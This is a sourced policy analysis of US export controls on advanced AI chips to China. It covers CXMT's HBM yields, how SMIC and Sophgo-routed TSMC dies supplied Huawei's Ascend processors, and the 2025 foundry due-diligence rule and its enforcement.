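The most likely Chinese supplier of high-bandwidth memory is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's largest DRAM maker. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported in late October, citing two unnamed people, that CXMT planned to start producing HBM3E even though as little as 20% of its output was usable. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, relays the Reuters yield as 20% to 30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, with production due to start within two months. Several other reports give the same range but don't independently confirm it.

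Reports differ on when CXMT started production, probably because they describe different stages of the same effort. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* and EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production*, from December, both say production has already begun in small quantities. The EconoTimes article adds that CXMT sent samples in October to two Chinese designers of AI chips, Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* describes the work as "risk production", meaning trial runs before a process is fully proven, and gives 2027 as a possible date for mass production. None of these reports contradicts Downing's finding in late November that no Chinese maker yet produced HBM in volume.

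At a yield of 25%, CXMT has to start four units for each one it can sell, while SK Hynix, at 70%, starts about 1.4. The technical gap may be narrower than the gap in yield, because losses compound with each layer. If the figures refer to eight-layer stacks and all the losses come from adding layers, a 25% yield means each layer succeeds about 84% of the time, and a 70% yield means about 96%. A moderate improvement at each layer would therefore nearly triple CXMT's output.

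The control also helps CXMT commercially. Few companies would start production at these yields in an open market, where they would compete with SK Hynix. With imports banned and stacks reportedly selling for $4,000, a maker that wastes three units out of four may still cover its costs. Critics often object that export controls create a protected market for the domestic industry, and the objection has some merit here. BIS would answer that the equipment controls are supposed to keep that industry small while the import ban is in place. Hess links CXMT's position to restrictions on importing critical equipment, but nobody has published enough about its production lines to show whether a lack of TSV tools is holding it back.

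### What could change

BIS issued a temporary general licence alongside the HBM control. The licence lets companies from outside China keep sending HBM to Chinese plants for products whose final use raises no concern, such as consumer electronics. The 2024 rule set the licence to expire on 31 December 2026. Unless it were extended, those companies would then need individual licences or the exception for older memory.

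Enforcement may tighten before the rules do. Jo (2026), in *Nvidia scandal raises export risks for Korean chipmakers*, reports that Samsung and SK Hynix could face stricter compliance demands if US authorities scrutinize Nvidia's AI chips more closely. To help against the smuggling that The Information describes, those demands would have to include finding out what kind of processor the two companies' customers attach to the memory.

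## How did Huawei and SMIC get round the rules, and how does the 2025 foundry rule respond?

Huawei needs processor dies as well as memory. It turned to the Chinese foundry SMIC after TSMC stopped taking its orders in 2020 (Fortune, 2024). Huawei also ended up with TSMC dies that another company had ordered.

### SMIC's 7 nm process

BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, but the presumption of denial covered only equipment uniquely required for making chips at 10 nm or below. SMIC couldn't get extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns, but it could still get older deep ultraviolet machines because factories also use them to make much less advanced chips.

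These older machines can't print the lines of a 7 nm design close enough together in one exposure, so SMIC splits the pattern over several, with later ones filling the gaps left by earlier ones. TSMC made its first 7 nm chips the same way. Each extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up almost perfectly with the last, which raises costs and tends to lower the yield.

In September 2023 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, identified a 7 nm SMIC processor in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. Gina Raimondo told the House Science Committee that month that the government had no evidence SMIC could make such chips "at scale". In March 2024 Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that SMIC had "potentially" broken US law by supplying Huawei, but neither his remark nor Raimondo's was a formal finding.

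Huawei later sold millions of phones with SMIC processors, so Raimondo's doubt proved wrong for phone chips. AI processors are harder to make because their dies are larger. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, about 61% of phone-sized 1 cm² dies would work, compared with 2% of 8 cm² dies.

### TSMC dies in Huawei's AI processors

In October 2024 TechInsights found a TSMC die in the Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's AI processors. TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer (Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, 2025). Two unnamed people told Reuters that the die TSMC made for Sophgo matched the one in the 910B (BusinessWorld, *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*).

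BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025 but has not published a full account of what happened. The House Select Committee on China (2026) goes further and calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei. It puts the value of the wafers at about $500 million, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis. heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei* reports that Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC made nearly three million dies of this design. The two estimates imply a price of about $170 per die, which is plausible for a large die at 7 nm.

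Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. Huawei said it had not had chips made at TSMC since the 2020 restrictions. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020 and is cooperating with the Commerce Department, according to TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei*. None of the three statements explains how the die got into the 910B.

The law allows a penalty of up to twice the value of the illegal sales, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* explains. For $500 million of wafers, that comes to $1 billion, the figure Reuters' sources gave in April 2025. The committee was still calling the penalty "potential" in August 2026.

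TSMC may not have known where the dies were going, but TechSpot argues that it should have been suspicious when a small company known mainly for its links to a maker of cryptocurrency-mining hardware came to it with a complex AI die. Jeffrey Kessler, who now heads BIS, called the reports "a huge concern" at his nomination hearing in February 2025.

Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, joins two 910B-type dies in one package. Heim's three million dies would therefore make at most 1.5 million 910Cs, before any packaging losses. In a December 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited a TechInsights finding that the 910C's critical parts came from TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. If so, the 910C combined all three elements of the workaround, which are foreign dies, foreign memory and packaging beyond the reach of US law.

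### How many Ascend chips can Huawei make?

On 12 June 2025 Kessler told a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee that Huawei's capacity for Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000", and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. He also warned against "a false sense of security", since China was catching up quickly, according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*.

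Later revenue figures suggest that the estimate was low or left something out. China Money Network's *Huawei Chip Revenue Surges Despite American Export Controls* (2026) puts Huawei's chip revenue at $7.5 billion in 2025 and forecasts about $12 billion for 2026. If all the 2025 revenue came from 200,000 Ascends, each would have sold for $37,500. At an assumed price of $25,000, Huawei would have sold 300,000. But the revenue may include other chips, and Kessler may have counted only new production, while Huawei could also sell processors built from stockpiled TSMC dies.

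In Senate testimony, Feith (2026) cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei's 2026 output will be equivalent to 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, against 6.89 million for the United States. Feith also said that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. On that ratio, the estimate corresponds to 310,000 to 1.3 million Ascend chips. Even the low end is above Kessler's ceiling for 2025, which fits his warning about growth.

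Huawei's total computing power is still far behind Nvidia's, at roughly a twenty-fifth, according to Somala and Bye's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026). ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Huawei's Eric Xu said in autumn 2026 that Ascend outsells Nvidia in China, but that is easier while export controls hold back Nvidia's sales there. Huawei has also admitted that it can't make enough chips to meet demand, as Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports.

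### The January 2025 foundry rule

The Sophgo case showed how little a foundry could check. Since 2023 BIS had told foundries to treat an order as suspicious if the finished product would contain HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) conceded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits in 3A090. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a much more powerful product. Even a foundry that did the packaging itself might be barred by contract from analysing the customer's design.

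The new rule reverses the starting point. When a foundry or an OSAT exports a logic die made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, it must presume that the die is a controlled data-centre chip. The customer's word is no longer enough. The exporter can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- **The designer is approved or authorised.** It then states the chip's TPP and performance density, and the exporter can rely on those figures if they are below the limits. BIS approved 33 designers at the start, including Nvidia, Apple and MediaTek. Authorised designers are other firms based in Taiwan or certain allied countries, without a Chinese parent, that agree to have the foundry report on them to BIS.
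- **The foundry packages the die itself**, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- **An approved OSAT packages it** and confirms the same. The first list had 24 companies, including ASE, Amkor and TSMC, and none based in China.

BIS chose the process and the transistor count because companies can verify them. The foundry knows which process it used, and the packager knows how many dies went into the package. The exporter calculates the aggregated approximated transistor count by multiplying each die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding the results. This method usually overstates the true number, so in close cases the exporter can count from the design file instead.

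Take a die of 300 mm² on a process that fits 90 million transistors into each square millimetre. It has 27 billion transistors (300 × 90 million), and two of them in one package have 54 billion. The old warning sign would apply to the pair if the package also had HBM, but the foundry might see only an order for single dies. Under the 2025 rule as BIS first wrote it, the outcomes are:

| Shipment | Transistors in finished package | Presumption |
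|---|---|---|
| One die, packaged by the foundry in Taiwan | 27 billion | overcome |
| Two dies, packaged together by an approved OSAT | 54 billion | stands, unless an approved or authorised designer vouches for the chip |
| One bare die, sent to an unapproved packager | nobody qualified can confirm | stands, with the same exception |

The bare die is the important case because, although it has the same 27 billion transistors as the die in the first row, the foundry can't tell whether it will be packaged alone or with another die. As a Chinese company, Sophgo could not have become an approved or authorised designer, so TSMC would have needed a licence under this rule to send it bare dies.

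For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The rule gives no higher figure for 2028, so on a literal reading the limit drops back to 30 billion that year. BIS did not fix this gap in its February 2025 correction. Under one sentence of the corrected note, exporters must also presume that chips *below* the limits are controlled, which contradicts the rest of the note. BIS had written "exceeding" in its January explanation, so this is almost certainly a drafting error.

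A low transistor count is only a rough sign of low performance. At the H200's ratio of computing power to transistors, a chip with 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,900, above the 4,800 limit. The low count removes only the presumption, so the chip would still need a licence for China, but the foundry would again have to determine its performance itself.

### Objections and the April 2026 deadline

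As well as AI chips, the presumption covers processors for phones, cars and network equipment if they use modern transistors, and their designers have to join a list or use a packager that is on one. The trade body SIA (2025) devoted a separate part of its comments on the rule to questions about the foundry provisions. BIS argues that the three routes let most trade continue without a licence, since designers in Taiwan and the allied countries bring in the vast majority of foundries' revenue. It expected only 375 extra licence applications a year. BIS also presents the rule as a response to companies that had asked for clearer guidance. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* gives this some support, noting that foundries had found it very hard to detect false specifications.

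Authorised status was supposed to be temporary. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains that from 13 April 2026, a designer would keep it only by applying for full approval, and then for just 180 days. On 7 April 2026, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026, to give designers more time to apply and BIS more time to process the applications. A firm that applies on the last day can therefore stay authorised until late June 2027 without BIS having approved it.

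### Enforcement of the foundry rule

The foundry rule determines when an exporter must treat a die as controlled, but whether a controlled die needs a licence depends on its destination, under a separate provision. Exports to China have needed one since 2022, while the requirement for places such as Singapore and Malaysia came from the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in the same week as the foundry rule. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.

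In a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that this decision had removed the foundry rule's licence requirement, so that foundries could again ship advanced dies to unvetted middlemen in third countries. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, raised the same problem in August but treated it as an ambiguity. To his committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule.

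Kessler had testified in July that supplying a Chinese front company would break US controls. According to Warren, he did not confirm that BIS was enforcing the worldwide licence requirement. That requirement lets BIS examine an order before the dies ship, whereas a ban on supplying front companies helps only once someone has recognised the front.

BIS settled part of the dispute in November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinds the worldwide requirement and requires licences for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, as well as the countries older rules already covered. It exempts shipments to US-headquartered companies if the exporter reports them.

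The same rule gives designers in countries that need a licence fewer ways to overcome the presumption. According to Morrison Foerster, the change affects designers that are neither approved nor authorised, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. A front company in Singapore could previously order the 27-billion-transistor die and rely on an approved packager's transistor count, but that may no longer be enough. In the Korean trade-press report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, 이 (2026) describes the packager route as sharply cut back and warns that Samsung's foundry and Korean packagers could suffer.

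No penalty under the foundry rule appears to be public. A joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) reports 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations but does not mention the rule. The lack of public penalties could mean that foundries are complying or that BIS has not looked hard enough. According to Legis1, Kessler called his enforcement unit overburdened at the July hearing and defended a request for $215 million more for BIS.

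### Why the rule cannot reach SMIC's dies

The foundry rule works only if the foundry checks whether it needs a licence before it ships, and SMIC has little reason to check. It is already on the Entity List and delivers its dies to Huawei inside China. The foreign direct product rule may formally prohibit those deliveries without a licence, but BIS would refuse SMIC one anyway.

The list of approved packagers doesn't help here either. Wilcox points out that Tongfu's permanent licence from AMD lets it use the technology for any customer at its plants in Suzhou and Penang, Malaysia. TSMC can't rely on Tongfu's transistor counts because Tongfu isn't on the list, but being left off the list doesn't stop Tongfu from packaging dies from SMIC.

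On 13 May 2025 BIS tried to discourage use of the finished chips by issuing guidance that anyone who uses the Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D risks breaking US law, because Huawei probably had them designed or made in violation of export controls. Its press release at first said that this applied "anywhere in the world", but BIS later removed the phrase. The warning can deter foreign buyers, but by Kessler's own estimate nearly all of the chips stay in China.

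That leaves restricting the supply of equipment to SMIC, which McGuire (2025), in testimony to a House subcommittee, treats as one of the strongest tools the United States has. BIS seems to be using it, since almost all of the penalties it imposed in a burst of enforcement in early 2026 concerned shipments to SMIC, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks. Penalties may discourage other suppliers, but SMIC can keep making dies with its existing machines as long as it can find spare parts and people to service them.
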